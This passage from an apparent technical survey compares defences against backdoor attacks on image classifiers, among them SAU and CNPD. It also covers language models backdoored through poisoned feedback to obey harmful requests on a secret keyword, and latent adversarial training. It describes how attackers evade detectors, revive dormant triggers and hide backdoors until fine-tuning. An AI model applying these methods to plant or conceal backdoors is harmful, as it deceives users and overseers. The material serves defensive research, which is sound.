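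Mu and colleagues use the effect to repair a backdoored model without identifying the target label. Their defence, Progressive Backdoor Erasing, generates untargeted adversarial examples on the model and fine-tunes it to give them their true labels. If these examples act like triggered images, this breaks the link between the trigger and the target label. A second round of fine-tuning on unaltered images restores accuracy. With clean data, the defence reduced the success rates of all five attacks they tried on CIFAR-10 to between 0.46% and 1.39%, and those of the all-to-all versions to about 1% or less.

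The defence can also start from the poisoned training set, using a random sample of it to repair the model. It then compares the logits of the original and repaired models on every training image. Poisoned images should produce large differences, so it uses the images with the smallest differences as the sample for the next round. This worked well against Blended and WaNet, but BadNets still succeeded on 11.30% of images. Mu and colleagues explain that a few visible patches left in the sample are enough to preserve the backdoor.

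A real defender may get worse results than these, because Mu and colleagues chose a different perturbation size for each backdoor attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. The size could matter a great deal, since a search limited to faint changes may fail to imitate a visible trigger.

### A weaker signal in vision transformers

The strongest evidence against relying on these counts comes from Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them, whereas the networks in the experiments above use convolutions. The researchers ran five steps of PGD, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, on 3,200 clean images for each model. The table gives the share that ended up in the target label when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data:

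| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 19.6% | 7.6% | Not tested |
| Blended | 19.5% | 0.2% | Not tested |
| Trojan | 17.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| SSBA | 15.9% | 0.1% | 69.5% |
| WaNet | 37.6% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| BPP | 20.5% | 41.5% | Not tested |
| Input-Aware | Not tested | 0% | Not tested |
| Even share for one class | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

On CIFAR-10, every target label received more than an even share of the images. On CIFAR-100, four of the seven target labels received less than an even share, and the one for the Blended attack received only 7 of the 3,200 images. A defender who chose the most common class as the target would have been wrong in all four cases.

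A share above the even level isn't enough to identify the target label either. On CIFAR-100, BadNets and WaNet sent several times the even share to the target label, but Karayalçin and colleagues found other classes that attracted about as many images. They conclude that the drift towards the target label is largely confined to datasets with few classes. The CIFAR-10 figures are also hard to interpret without a clean model for comparison, because the target label was "airplane" in every case and the shares for Blended, SSBA and Trojan barely changed as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 10%. Some of the excess may reflect how often adversarial attacks produce "airplane" in any model.

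The signal can also change abruptly between models, and it can be weak even when the backdoor is strong. For SSBA on Tiny ImageNet, the share was 3.8% when the attacker poisoned 5% of the data and 69.5% at 10%, although the trigger worked on about 99% of images in both models. For BPP on CIFAR-10, the share rose from 32.2% at a poisoning rate of 1% to 59.3% at 5%, then fell to 20.5% at 10%.

To test whether the attacks used the backdoor, Karayalçin and colleagues calculated a trigger direction for each layer, which is the average difference between the layer's activations for triggered and clean versions of the same images. They then measured how closely the effect of each adversarial change lined up with this direction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In a middle layer of the CIFAR-100 models, adversarial examples that reached the target label averaged 0.84 for BPP and 0.72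 for WaNet, while those that ended at other labels averaged 0.21 and −0.18. For BadNets, both groups averaged 0.08, so even the examples that reached the target label probably did so without using the backdoor.

The researchers think PGD can imitate subtle triggers because these fit within its limit on the size of the change, whereas a bright patch or a clearly visible pattern does not. A larger limit might therefore improve the counts for BadNets and Blended, but it would also give the search more ways to reach other classes.

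### Reading the target from the weights

Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a test that needs no images. In a vision transformer, each layer adds its output to a running set of numbers, and the final layer compares part of this set with one stored direction per class. A backdoor that works as a shortcut may cause an early layer's output to point almost directly in the target class's direction.

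The test multiplies each class's direction by the output weights of the first few layers and adds up the results larger than a threshold. It then compares the two highest class scores:

$$Z = \frac{s_{top} - s_{second}}{\max(\mathrm{std},\, \text{threshold})}$$

Here std is the standard deviation of all the scores except the highest. If *Z* is more than 3, the test reports a backdoor with the top class as its target. For instance, scores of 9 and 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5 give a *Z* of 4. The calculation takes about a minute per model.

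The test detected WaNet and BPP easily, and for WaNet it identified the right class with many combinations of layer count and threshold. SSBA was a borderline case, and the test didn't work on patch triggers such as Trojan. The researchers describe the results for each attack but don't give an overall rate for identifying the target correctly. A defender would also have to choose the number of layers and the threshold without knowing which combination works, and the researchers say an attacker who controls the training could evade the test fairly easily.

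The weight test does best on WaNet and BPP, where PGD also finds the trigger direction, so its agreement with the counts adds less confidence than agreement between two unrelated tests would. Neural Cleanse is a better complement to the counts because it is strongest on small patches.

### Guessing from the runner-up class

NPD's guess for each clean image is the runner-up class:

$$\hat{t}(x) = \arg\max_{k\neq y} z_k(x)$$

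The defence re-estimates the target label for every batch, using the model as repaired so far. This takes only a forward pass, so it needs very little computation compared with the search that follows.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the rule, which guesses a target for each image, suits a defender who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect. In an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, any single label is the right target for only one of the ten true classes, or about 250 of the defender's 2,500 images. Separate guesses can in principle be right for all 2,500. They also allow for an attacker who uses several triggers with different targets, and the defender doesn't need to know which kind of attack it is.

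But the rule doesn't use the attacker's mapping in any way. With the usual shift by one class, CIFAR-10's cats have "deer" as their target, while the runner-up for a cat is more likely to be "dog". The results for all-to-all BadNets don't show a clear benefit from the rule. The table compares NPD with fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, retrains the model and makes no use of a target:

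| Dataset | Attack success before | After NPD | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.42% | 0.89% | 1.31% |
| GTSRB | 92.33% | 9.33% | 0.51% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.81% | 5.57% | 3.19% |

These figures, from the 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues, measure how well the whole defence worked, not how often the guessed label was right. They show that all-to-all BadNets is a weak test of the rule, because a defence that used no target label did better on two of the three datasets.

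The runner-up rule also depends on scores for clean images, which the backdoor may not affect. Suppose a linear classifier scores a picture of a cat 2 points lower for "dog" than for "cat", and 5 points lower for "truck". The difference between the "cat" and "dog" weight vectors has a norm of 2. For "cat" and "truck" the norm is 20, because the backdoor has given "truck" very large weights on the trigger's pixels. The boundary with "dog" is therefore 1 unit away, and the boundary with "truck" is 0.25 units away. The rule picks "dog", although "truck" is much easier to reach. An untargeted attack has a better chance of finding "truck", since each unit of movement in the right direction closes that gap by 20 points.

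### Similar classes in clean models

A class can be a common runner-up, or a common result of untargeted attacks, simply because it resembles the true class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* reports that untargeted PGD made an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classify more than 40% of cats as dogs and almost half of dogs as cats. The share of cats classified as dogs was about as large as the share Mu and colleagues took as a sign of a backdoor, though this model had none.

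The gradient explains why. If the last layer gives class *k* the weight vector $w_k$, then the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the features entering that layer is

$$\sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,(w_k - w_y)$$

Each term points from the true class towards one wrong class and is weighted by the wrong class's probability. This is why the untargeted search in the earlier example pushed a cat mostly towards "dog". The paper on hard-class pairs derives a similar formula and concludes that untargeted attacks are in effect targeted at the most similar class. The runner-up rule picks the class with the largest weight in this sum.

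Mu and colleagues, by contrast, say that adversarial examples for a clean model spread evenly over the wrong classes. Both findings can be true if the even spread applies only to totals. Suppose the ten classes formed five similar pairs, and every attack moved an image into the other class of its pair. Each class would then receive 10% of the adversarial examples, even though the result for any one image was predictable.

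For an all-to-one attack, totals over all the images are more reliable than counts for one true class because similarities between pairs of classes partly cancel out, though not completely if one class resembles many others. For an all-to-all attack, the defender must count each true class separately, so these similarities don't cancel out. If 40% of cats are classified as dogs, the defender can't tell from the count alone whether the cause is a backdoor or the similarity between cats and dogs.

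A clean model trained on similar data would give a baseline, but a defender who had one would have little need to repair the backdoored model. A smaller or less accurate clean model might still show which pairs of classes are naturally similar.

### One label or a separate guess for each image

For a single target and a small, fixed trigger, one global estimate has a clear advantage because it combines the evidence from every clean image. If the estimate is right, every training example targets the correct class. NPD guesses the target for each image without using the other images, so it may choose "dog" for every cat even if the evidence from the other nine classes supports "truck".

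When there are several targets, whether Neural Cleanse detects them depends on how many there are. In the example of ten mask sizes, if the attacker plants triggers of size 9 for the four classes with the smallest masks, the typical spread grows, but those classes are still 2.3 units below the median and Neural Cleanse flags all four. With a fifth such trigger, the median falls to 35.5, the small masks are only 0.7 units below it, and the test flags no classes. A defender who kept only the smallest mask would also miss all but one of the targets. In an all-to-all attack, a global test has little to detect, because no class stands out and a trigger moves only one true class into each target.

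Counting by true class is a compromise between a global label and a guess for each image, but it needs enough data. On CIFAR-10 the defender has about 250 clean images per class. If 40% of the attacked images from one class go to the same wrong class, that class receives 100 images, compared with about 28 if they were spread evenly. On Tiny ImageNet the defender has about 25 images per class, so a 4% share would be a single image. Pooling all 5,000 images makes a 4% share easy to measure, because it is 200 images compared with 25 for an even spread, but it loses the mapping that the defender needs for an all-to-all attack. Pooling also doesn't show whether the excess comes from a backdoor or from similarity.

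All the methods work less well when there are more classes. Neural Cleanse takes longer and raises more false alarms, untargeted attacks can end up in a larger number of similar classes, and the runner-up rule has more wrong classes to choose from. The defender can save time by combining methods. On Tiny ImageNet, untargeted attacks could reduce 200 classes to a shortlist of ten. Reconstructing triggers for those ten, plus 20 others for comparison, would take about two hours instead of 14. But the shortlist would miss the true target if its counts were as low as those for Blended on CIFAR-100.

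An attacker who knows which estimation method the defender uses can make the target label harder to find. Spreading the trigger over the whole image helps against Neural Cleanse, and using a visible pattern helps against PGD with a small perturbation limit. The Blended attack does both, although its inventors didn't design it to evade either method. The attacker can also make the runner-up rule less reliable by choosing a target that looks unlike most other classes, such as "truck" in a dataset of animals.

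Even when the target label is hidden during inspection, a successful attack reveals it by making the model output that label. Zhu and colleagues base their class-conditional defence on reading the label from this output.

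## Defences that do not rely on one estimated label

A defender can avoid relying on one target label by preparing for every class and using the backdoored model's predictions to select the relevant one. The class-conditional neural polarizer (CNPD) does this at inference, and Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) does it during training. Both depend on the backdoored model responding to the trigger, so their guarantees weaken when the trigger often fails.

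### A filter that depends on the class

CNPD extends NPD, a defence by Zhu and colleagues that adds one small trainable layer to a frozen network. NPD applies the same layer to every image, whereas CNPD's layer also takes a class label as input, so it can treat the same features differently for different labels. Let $h_k$ be the network with this layer set to class *k*. Training should make $h_k$ resist changes that push images into class *k*.

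Two of the three versions of CNPD train the filter as follows:

1. For each clean image in the batch, draw a wrong class *k* at random.
2. Use targeted PGD to push the image towards *k*.
3. Compute the loss on the altered image with the filter set to *k*, and on the clean image with the filter set to its true class.
4. Update the filter and leave the rest of the network frozen.

The loss has the same three parts as NPD's. Training with random labels made the attack success rate oscillate when all labels shared the same layer. Here the filter also takes the label as an input, so training against "dog" need not undo what the filter has learned about "truck".

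In use, the defender runs each input through the network twice. The first pass uses the backdoored model without the filter, and its answer sets the filter for the second:

$$H(x) = h_k(x), \qquad k = h_{bd}(x)$$

Suppose the attacker's target is "truck". The table traces four inputs through both passes:

| Input | First pass | Filter setting | Second pass, if the defence works |
|---|---|---|---|
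| Cat with the trigger | Truck | Truck | Cat |
| Clean cat | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Clean truck | Truck | Truck | Truck |
| Clean cat that the model mistakes for a dog | Dog | Dog | Dog or cat |

If the trigger works, the first pass outputs "truck", and that output selects the right filter. The defender therefore doesn't have to work out in advance which class the attacker chose.

Zhu and colleagues put the filter at the last convolutional layer, and the earlier layers produce the same outputs in both passes. The defender can store those outputs and rerun only the end of the network, so the second pass takes less computation than the first. But the defender has to keep the backdoored model in service, because its prediction determines which filter to use.

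### What clean inputs lose

A clean truck and a triggered cat misclassified as a truck both go through the "truck" filter. If the trigger activates the same features as a real truck, suppressing it also makes real trucks harder to recognise. A clean cat doesn't have this problem, but it goes through the "cat" filter, which training has made resistant to false "cat" classifications. Every correctly classified image therefore goes through the filter most likely to reject its class.

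Zhu and colleagues measured how often the two passes disagree because they also use disagreement to detect triggered inputs. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the passes disagreed on 99.68% of triggered images and 5.52% of clean ones. The rate for clean images ranged from 3.41% in the Trojan model to 6.91% in the WaNet model.

Some of those changes corrected mistakes or replaced one wrong answer with another. Averaged over the same eight attacks, clean accuracy fell by only 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the version of CNPD. If 5.5% of labels changed and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, at most about 3.4% of clean images went from right to wrong.

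The comparison would be less useful as an alarm than these rates suggest. If 10 of 10,000 inputs carried the trigger, the detector would flag all or nearly all of them, along with about 550 clean inputs. It does have an advantage over STRIP, an older detector, against all-to-all attacks. It flagged 99.66% of the triggered images from all-to-all BadNets, while STRIP flagged 0.56%.

### Three ways to build the filter

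The simplest version, r-CNPD, trains a separate layer for each class, using only adversarial examples aimed at that class. For the attacker's target class, this is the same as NPD with a known target. The number of added weights grows with the number of classes. Each layer has about 262,000 weights in the main test network, so 200 classes need about 52 million, compared with about 11 million in the network itself.

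The second version, e-CNPD, uses one filter for all classes. It represents each class by a small grid of numbers and adds this grid to the features as an extra channel. The combined features go through a convolution, a step that sets negative values to zero, and another convolution. Setting negative values to zero lets the class determine which features are kept. Without that step, the grid could only shift the features by a fixed amount, because each class's grid is the same for every image.

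The third version, a-CNPD, uses the attention mechanism from language models. It stores a code for each class and computes from that code how much each input channel contributes to each output channel. Because these weights don't depend on the image, the trained a-CNPD amounts to a separate linear filter for each class, as in r-CNPD, but it builds the filters from short codes and shared parameters.

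The table gives averages over nine of the ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and all ten on the other two datasets. Before the defence, average accuracy was 93.0% on CIFAR-10, 97.5% on GTSRB and 56.2% on Tiny ImageNet.

| | Separate filters | Class embeddings | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attack success | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 91.9% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| GTSRB, attack success | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
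| GTSRB, clean accuracy | 97.2% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, attack success | Not reported | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy | Not reported | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, training time | 504 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

The attention version is the best choice on these figures, though the differences in accuracy are small. On Tiny ImageNet, separate filters took about 60 times as long to train, and Zhu and colleagues give no results showing what the extra time achieved. The 504 minutes measured for separate filters may also understate the full training time. Zhu and colleagues list 200 epochs for that version, but at NPD's speed, 200 epochs for each of 200 classes would take about four days, so the timed run was probably much shorter.

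The versions also differ in training length, and the paper gives two sets of loss weights for r-CNPD on CIFAR-10, 0.5 in one place and 0.1 in another. The filter's design may therefore not explain all the differences.

The attention version needed only ten epochs on CIFAR-10. Because the label is random, an image from outside the target class gets the attacker's label about once in those ten epochs. The same is true over the 200 epochs of training on Tiny ImageNet. Training the shared parameters on one class probably helps with others.

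Both compact versions still worked with 50 clean CIFAR-10 images. The average success rate across seven attacks was 1.16% with embeddings and 3.46% with attention, while clean accuracy fell to 86.07% and 88.88% respectively. More data didn't always help the attention version, as the Trojan trigger succeeded on 20.70% of images after training on 250 clean images but on only 2.02% after training on 50.

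### The bound when the trigger always works

Zhu and colleagues give two theoretical results. In the first, they prove that a suitable filter exists for a simplified model trained with squared loss. For each class, there is a linear projection of the features that removes any correlation between the model's output and the presence of the trigger. The proof builds this projection using knowledge of which images are poisoned, which a defender doesn't have. It also doesn't show that adversarial training finds the projection, or that the projection preserves accuracy.

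The second result is an upper bound on the backdoor risk. They define

$$R_{cnpd}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{-t}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_{-t}}\ \sum_{k\neq y} \mathbb{1}[h_{bd}(x_\Delta)=k]\ \max_{\|\delta\|\leq\rho}\mathbb{1}[h(x+\delta)=k]$$

At most one term of the inner sum can be 1, because the backdoored model gives the triggered image $x_\Delta$ a single label. If the trigger always works, that label is *t* for every image in $\mathcal{D}_{-t}$, and the theorem $R_{bd}\leq R_{cnpd}$ becomes the earlier targeted bound. With CNPD, a defender can apply this bound without knowing *t*. Every triggered image selects the filter for *t*, so the defence's backdoor risk is that of $h_t$, which can't exceed $R_{tadv}(h_t)$.

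### When the trigger works only on some inputs

If the trigger fails in the first pass, the defence applies the filter for a label other than the target. Suppose the backdoored model gives a triggered cat a score of 6 for "cat" and 5 for "truck". The first pass outputs "cat", so the defence applies the "cat" filter. If that filter lowers the "cat" score by 2 and leaves "truck" alone, the second pass outputs "truck", and the defence has made a failed attack succeed. Training gives some protection because the "cat" filter has to classify clean cats correctly, but that filter isn't specifically trained to resist the truck trigger.

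A bound for the whole two-pass system *H* has to allow for these images. A triggered image can end up as *t* in two ways. Either the first pass outputs *t*, in which case $R_{tadv}(h_t)$ covers the image, or the first pass outputs something else. If *S* contains the trigger's changes,

$$R_{bd}(H) \;\leq\; R_{tadv}(h_t) + 1 - R_{bd}(h_{bd})$$

The extra term is the share of images on which the trigger originally failed. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.01 percentage points for the Trojan attack, 6.21 for all-to-one BadNets and 25.72 for Adap-Blend. These are worst-case values; on GTSRB the term for Adap-Blend is 20.69 points, but the attack's success rate after the attention version was 0.00%.

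An attacker who knows about the defence could exploit the gap by looking for a trigger that makes the first pass output some harmless class *k* and makes $h_k$ output *t*. The training never searches for such inputs.

### How SAU gets a label from the backdoored model

SAU repairs the whole network, so the defender can discard the backdoored model afterwards. During training, Wei and colleagues use the backdoored model's answer to each altered image as the label to train against. The outer level of their objective is

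$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\lambda_1 L_{CE}(x_i) + \lambda_2 L_{sar}(x_i+\delta_i)\Big]$$

where the second loss is

$$L_{sar}(x+\delta) = -\,\mathbb{1}[\tilde{y}\neq y]\,\log\big(1-p_{\tilde{y}}(x+\delta;\theta)\big), \qquad \tilde{y} = h_{bd}(x+\delta)$$

The inner level finds the change for each image:

$$\delta_i = \arg\max_{\delta\in S}\ \frac{\lambda_3}{2}\Big[-\log p_y(x_i+\delta;\theta) - \log p_y(x_i+\delta;\theta_{bd})\Big] - \lambda_4\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p(x_i+\delta;\theta),\,p(x_i+\delta;\theta_{bd})\big)$$

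The term in square brackets moves both models' predictions away from the true class, and the divergence term keeps those predictions similar, so the search is for adversarial examples that work on both models.

Suppose the search alters a picture of a cat until the backdoored and purified models both output "truck", and the purified model gives "truck" a probability of 0.8. The penalty is $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61. As training lowers the probability to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.11. If the search had led both models to "dog", the penalty would have applied to "dog" instead. If the backdoored model still recognises the altered cat, the penalty is zero and the image contributes only through the ordinary loss on its clean version.

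The method therefore doesn't need *t*, at the price of the two approximations to $R_{sub}$ described earlier: it treats the trigger as if it had worked on every image, and it averages over all *N* clean images. If $R_{share}$ is the share of those images with a shared adversarial example in *S*, the two corrections together give

$$R_{bd}(h) \;\leq\; \frac{N}{|\mathcal{D}_{-t}|}\,R_{share}(h) + 1 - R_{bd}(h_{bd})$$

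With ten equal classes and a shared risk of 4.5%, the bound on CIFAR-10 is 5.08% for the Blended attack and 15.27% for WaNet, whose trigger failed more often at the start. The bound's last term is the same as CNPD's, because both methods use the backdoored model's response to reveal the trigger.

The second correction is usually harmless. Wei and colleagues point out that changing the weight $\lambda_2$ can compensate for the constant factor, and that adding a trigger to an image of class *t* does no damage.

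### SAU's results

On CIFAR-10, SAU cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 96.91% to 2.51%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.04% to 90.41%. The purified models correctly classified an average of 79.69% of triggered images, the highest among the seven defences compared. On VGG19, the average attack success rate was 3.92% with SAU and 44.48% with i-BAU, the next best defence.

The best-known backdoor to survive the defence is WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, whose changes exceeded the perturbation limit, but a large trigger isn't the only cause of failure. When Wei and colleagues poisoned 5% of the Tiny ImageNet training data instead of 10%, the LF attack still worked on 44.27% of images, compared with 0.97% at the higher rate. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19, also at 5%, the SIG attack kept a success rate of 73.47%. The defence did better against heavier poisoning, reducing the success rates of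 BadNets, Blended and LF to below 5% when half the training data was poisoned.

An ablation on Tiny ImageNet shows which half of the method matters. Wei and colleagues replaced the search, the outer loss or both with the versions from ordinary adversarial training. They trained each variant for 20 epochs and repeated each run five times. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the clean accuracy:

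| Search | Outer loss | BadNets | Blended | LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | SAU | 0.27%, 50.60% | 0.02%, 51.47% | 0.72%, 51.31% |
| Shared | Ordinary | 0.30%, 37.21% | 1.77%, 38.35% | 0.17%, 36.68% |
| Ordinary | SAU | 28.57%, 53.05% | 69.22%, 53.16% | 68.65%, 52.57% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 2.48%, 46.66% | 38.03%, 46.39% | 13.68%, 46.69% |

Against the Blended attack, plain adversarial training left a success rate of 38.03% and an accuracy of 46.39%. With SAU, the success rate was 0.02% and the accuracy was 51.47%. The shared search is responsible for removing the backdoor, since every variant that used it kept the success rates of all three attacks below 2%.

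The outer loss accounts for the accuracy. With the ordinary outer loss, the shared search gave accuracy eight to ten points lower than the ordinary search did, probably because shared examples are harder to classify correctly.

Zhu and colleagues also ran SAU in their own tests, so the two methods should be compared there rather than across their separate papers. Over the attacks in the earlier table, the average attack success rate against SAU was 2.9% on CIFAR-10, 3.4% on GTSRB and 5.4% on Tiny ImageNet, so the attention version of CNPD did better on all three. A few failures explain much of the difference. Excluding Blended, which kept a success rate of 30.00%, would lower SAU's average on GTSRB to 0.4%, and excluding WaNet would lower its average on Tiny ImageNet to 1.3%.

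SAU's accuracy was also 3.0 points lower on CIFAR-10, mostly because it fell to 72.68% in the LF test. Wei and colleagues' own tests of the same two attacks gave an accuracy of 90.32% for LF on CIFAR-10 and a success rate of 3.41% for Blended on GTSRB. SAU's results evidently vary a good deal between runs or between backdoored models. SAU took 22 minutes to train on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 8.5 for the attention version.

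### All-to-all attacks and several triggers

Neither method needs modification for an all-to-all attack. CNPD selects the filter for each image's target label, so triggered images of cats and dogs can get different filters. SAU applies its penalty to whatever class the backdoored model outputs, which can differ from image to image.

Both papers tested all-to-all BadNets, and on CIFAR-10 they seem to have used the same backdoored model, since its accuracy and attack success rate are identical in the two. The table gives attack success rates from the 2025 paper:

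| Dataset and network | Before | SAU | Separate filters | Embeddings | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.42% | 1.30% | 2.23% | 0.86% | 1.64% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 84.39% | 1.52% | 3.16% | 3.33% | 0.58% |
| GTSRB | 92.33% | 0.31% | 2.43% | 1.09% | 0.53% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.81% | 6.07% | Not reported | 1.08% | 1.61% |

No method is consistently best. SAU did well except on Tiny ImageNet, where the attack kept more than a fifth of its original success rate. All-to-all BadNets is also easy to remove, as the fine-pruning results showed. Wei and colleagues provide stronger evidence for SAU, because they tested all-to-all versions of seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Of the seven defences they compared, SAU left the lowest average attack success rate. It reduced the success rate of Blended from 86.69% to 2.17%, LF from 89.96% to 1.11% and SIG from 90.61% to 1.48%. Neural Cleanse,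 which looks for one unusual class, barely changed the average, from 84.54% to 84.23%.

An attacker can also plant several triggers with different targets. If each input carries only one of them, CNPD should treat it like any other triggered input, because the first pass reveals that input's target. SAU's theory extends to this case, with a looser bound if some of the triggers were weak. But the all-to-all experiments use one trigger for all classes, so they don't test several triggers in one model.

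CNPD could have particular trouble with two triggers on the same input. Suppose a picture of a cat carries one trigger for "truck" and another for "dog", and the first pass outputs "truck". The "truck" filter may remove the first trigger and leave the second, making the final answer "dog". A third pass with the filter set to "dog" might help, but the defender would then have to decide when to stop adding passes. SAU's purified model has no filter to set to a particular label, so if training has weakened both triggers, it doesn't matter which one would have dominated.

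### Independent work and revived backdoors

The two papers aren't independent checks on each other, because Wei, Hongyuan Zha and Baoyuan Wu co-wrote both. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025), by an outside group including Dunnett and Arablouei, builds on SAU. It keeps SAU's two-level structure but removes parts of the network instead of retraining it. The method learns one mask that should switch off the backdoor, and an inverse mask that should switch off the parts needed for ordinary classification while keeping the backdoor.

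The search then looks for a change that makes the original model and the inversely masked model give the same wrong answer. The masked model has most of its ordinary parts switched off, so the two should agree mainly when the change activates the backdoor. This is a more direct attempt to isolate the backdoor than SAU's, which compares two complete classifiers and so also finds weaknesses that any trained model might have. The method needs no target label either, although the paper concentrates on attacks with a single target.

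Dunnett and colleagues report that their method beats earlier pruning defences and is competitive with the best fine-tuning defences, among which they include SAU. They claim a particular advantage in getting the model to assign triggered images their true class, which they say remains difficult for fine-tuning.

A trigger that no longer works can still have an effect inside the network. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) compares the activity of backdoor-related neurons before and after several defences. Its score is 1 if triggered images produce the same pattern as in the backdoored model and 0 if the pattern matches a clean model's. The score stayed high even when the attack success rate was close to zero.

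Zhu, Liang and Wu then revived the backdoors by adding a small perturbation to the original trigger. An attacker with the defended model's parameters can use PGD to find a single perturbation for all images. Without the parameters, the attacker can query the model repeatedly and use its scores to find the perturbation, or apply known defences to their own copy of the backdoored model and optimise the perturbation on the defended copies. They report that the method is effective across nine backdoor attacks and eight defences.

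For SAU, a revived trigger inside *S* is normally a shared adversarial example, because the backdoored model would also assign it to *t*. Training is meant to remove such examples, but the trigger can survive if the five-step search misses it or if the extra perturbation takes it outside *S*.

CNPD leaves the backdoor in place by design. It freezes every layer before the filter, so those layers respond to a triggered image exactly as they do in the backdoored model, and each would score 1 on the measure of surviving backdoor activity. A high score therefore means that the full backdoor returns if someone removes the filter, but it doesn't show that the attack can get past the filter.

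An attacker can also hide a backdoor by suppressing it before the defender receives the model, then rely on the user's own fine-tuning to bring it back. In *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024), which describes this attack, the suppressed triggers worked on only 0.07% to 0.60% of CIFAR-10 images. After ordinary fine-tuning, the BadNets trigger worked on 94.07% of images with ResNet18 and 97.35% with EfficientNet.

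Such a model violates the assumption that both methods share. If the trigger works on 0.6% of images when the defender receives the model, the correction in both bounds is 99.4 percentage points, and neither bound guarantees anything useful. CNPD's first pass would almost always output the true class and select the wrong filter. The frozen network might keep the backdoor dormant until someone fine-tuned it. SAU updates the whole network, so the repair could activate the backdoor. Its reference model, which is supposed to expose the trigger, would still classify nearly every triggered image correctly.

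## Known target outputs in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than picking from a fixed list as an image classifier does. The target of a backdoor can therefore be a particular sentence or a whole kind of behaviour, such as helping with harmful requests. A defender can often guess what behaviour an attacker would want without knowing the trigger. Two methods from 2024 search for changes inside the model that produce this behaviour, then train the model to resist them.

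### From a target class to a target behaviour

The probability that a model writes the completion *y* after the prompt *x* is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_j p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

If the attacker wants one fixed text, that text can replace the class *t* in the targeted loss. For example, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) tested a backdoor that made models start their answers with "You are stupid".

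An attacker who uses a backdoor to make a model obey harmful requests needs a different answer to each request. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) suggests this is why defences designed for misclassification or fixed tokens do poorly against such backdoors.

The loss on any one harmful answer can then be misleadingly low. Suppose a triggered model obeys a harmful request 90% of the time, with its answers spread evenly over 1,000 texts. Each text has a probability of 0.0009, so the penalty $-\log(1-P)$ on one of them is also about 0.0009. If a single target class had a probability of 90%, the penalty would be about 2.3. The defender can train against a few harmful answers, which may also suppress the rest, or penalise something that most of them share, such as an opening word.

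The defender can't try every target either, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token texts. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scanner called BAIT that avoids this search when the target is a fixed text. BAIT tries each possible first token and checks whether the model continues with unusually high confidence, as it would with a memorised target. The scanner doesn't work when the harmful answer depends on the request.

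### Latent adversarial training

PGD relies on small changes to the input, which are possible with pixels but not with words. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by perturbing the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They used this method to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger or the unwanted behaviour.

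Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model that turns a prompt into activations, and $g_\theta$ the part that turns activations into an answer. If $y_i$ is a good answer to prompt $x_i$, the untargeted form is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\leq\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The search raises the loss on the good answer, regardless of what the model outputs instead. If the good answer is a refusal, a perturbation that makes the model write nonsense counts as a success.

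The targeted form also uses a bad answer $\tilde{y}_i$. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives it as a single objective:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\leq\varepsilon} \Big[L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big) - L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)\Big]$$

Now the search also lowers the loss on the bad answer, so nonsense no longer scores well. Training does the opposite on both counts.

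Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a general targeted version of latent adversarial training. In its basic form, the search only lowers the loss on the bad answer. One of their training losses penalizes the bad answer with $-\log(1-P(\tilde{y}))$, the same penalty as for a target class. Unlike the subtracted loss above, this penalty approaches zero as the bad answer becomes unlikely, so suppressing it further barely reduces the loss.

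### The backdoor-removal experiments

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on five backdoored models from a competition run by Rando and colleagues. Each model had been trained on poisoned human feedback so that it gave harmful answers when a secret keyword was present.

The defender didn't know the keyword and had no examples of the model's triggered answers. They had a public dataset of prompts, each with a harmless answer and a harmful one. They also had a second dataset of helpful and unhelpful answers to preserve the model's usefulness. In another condition, the defender also had rough reconstructions of the triggers, called proxy triggers, from a team in the competition.

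The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. For a harmless answer $c_i$ and a harmful answer $r_i$, it uses the margin

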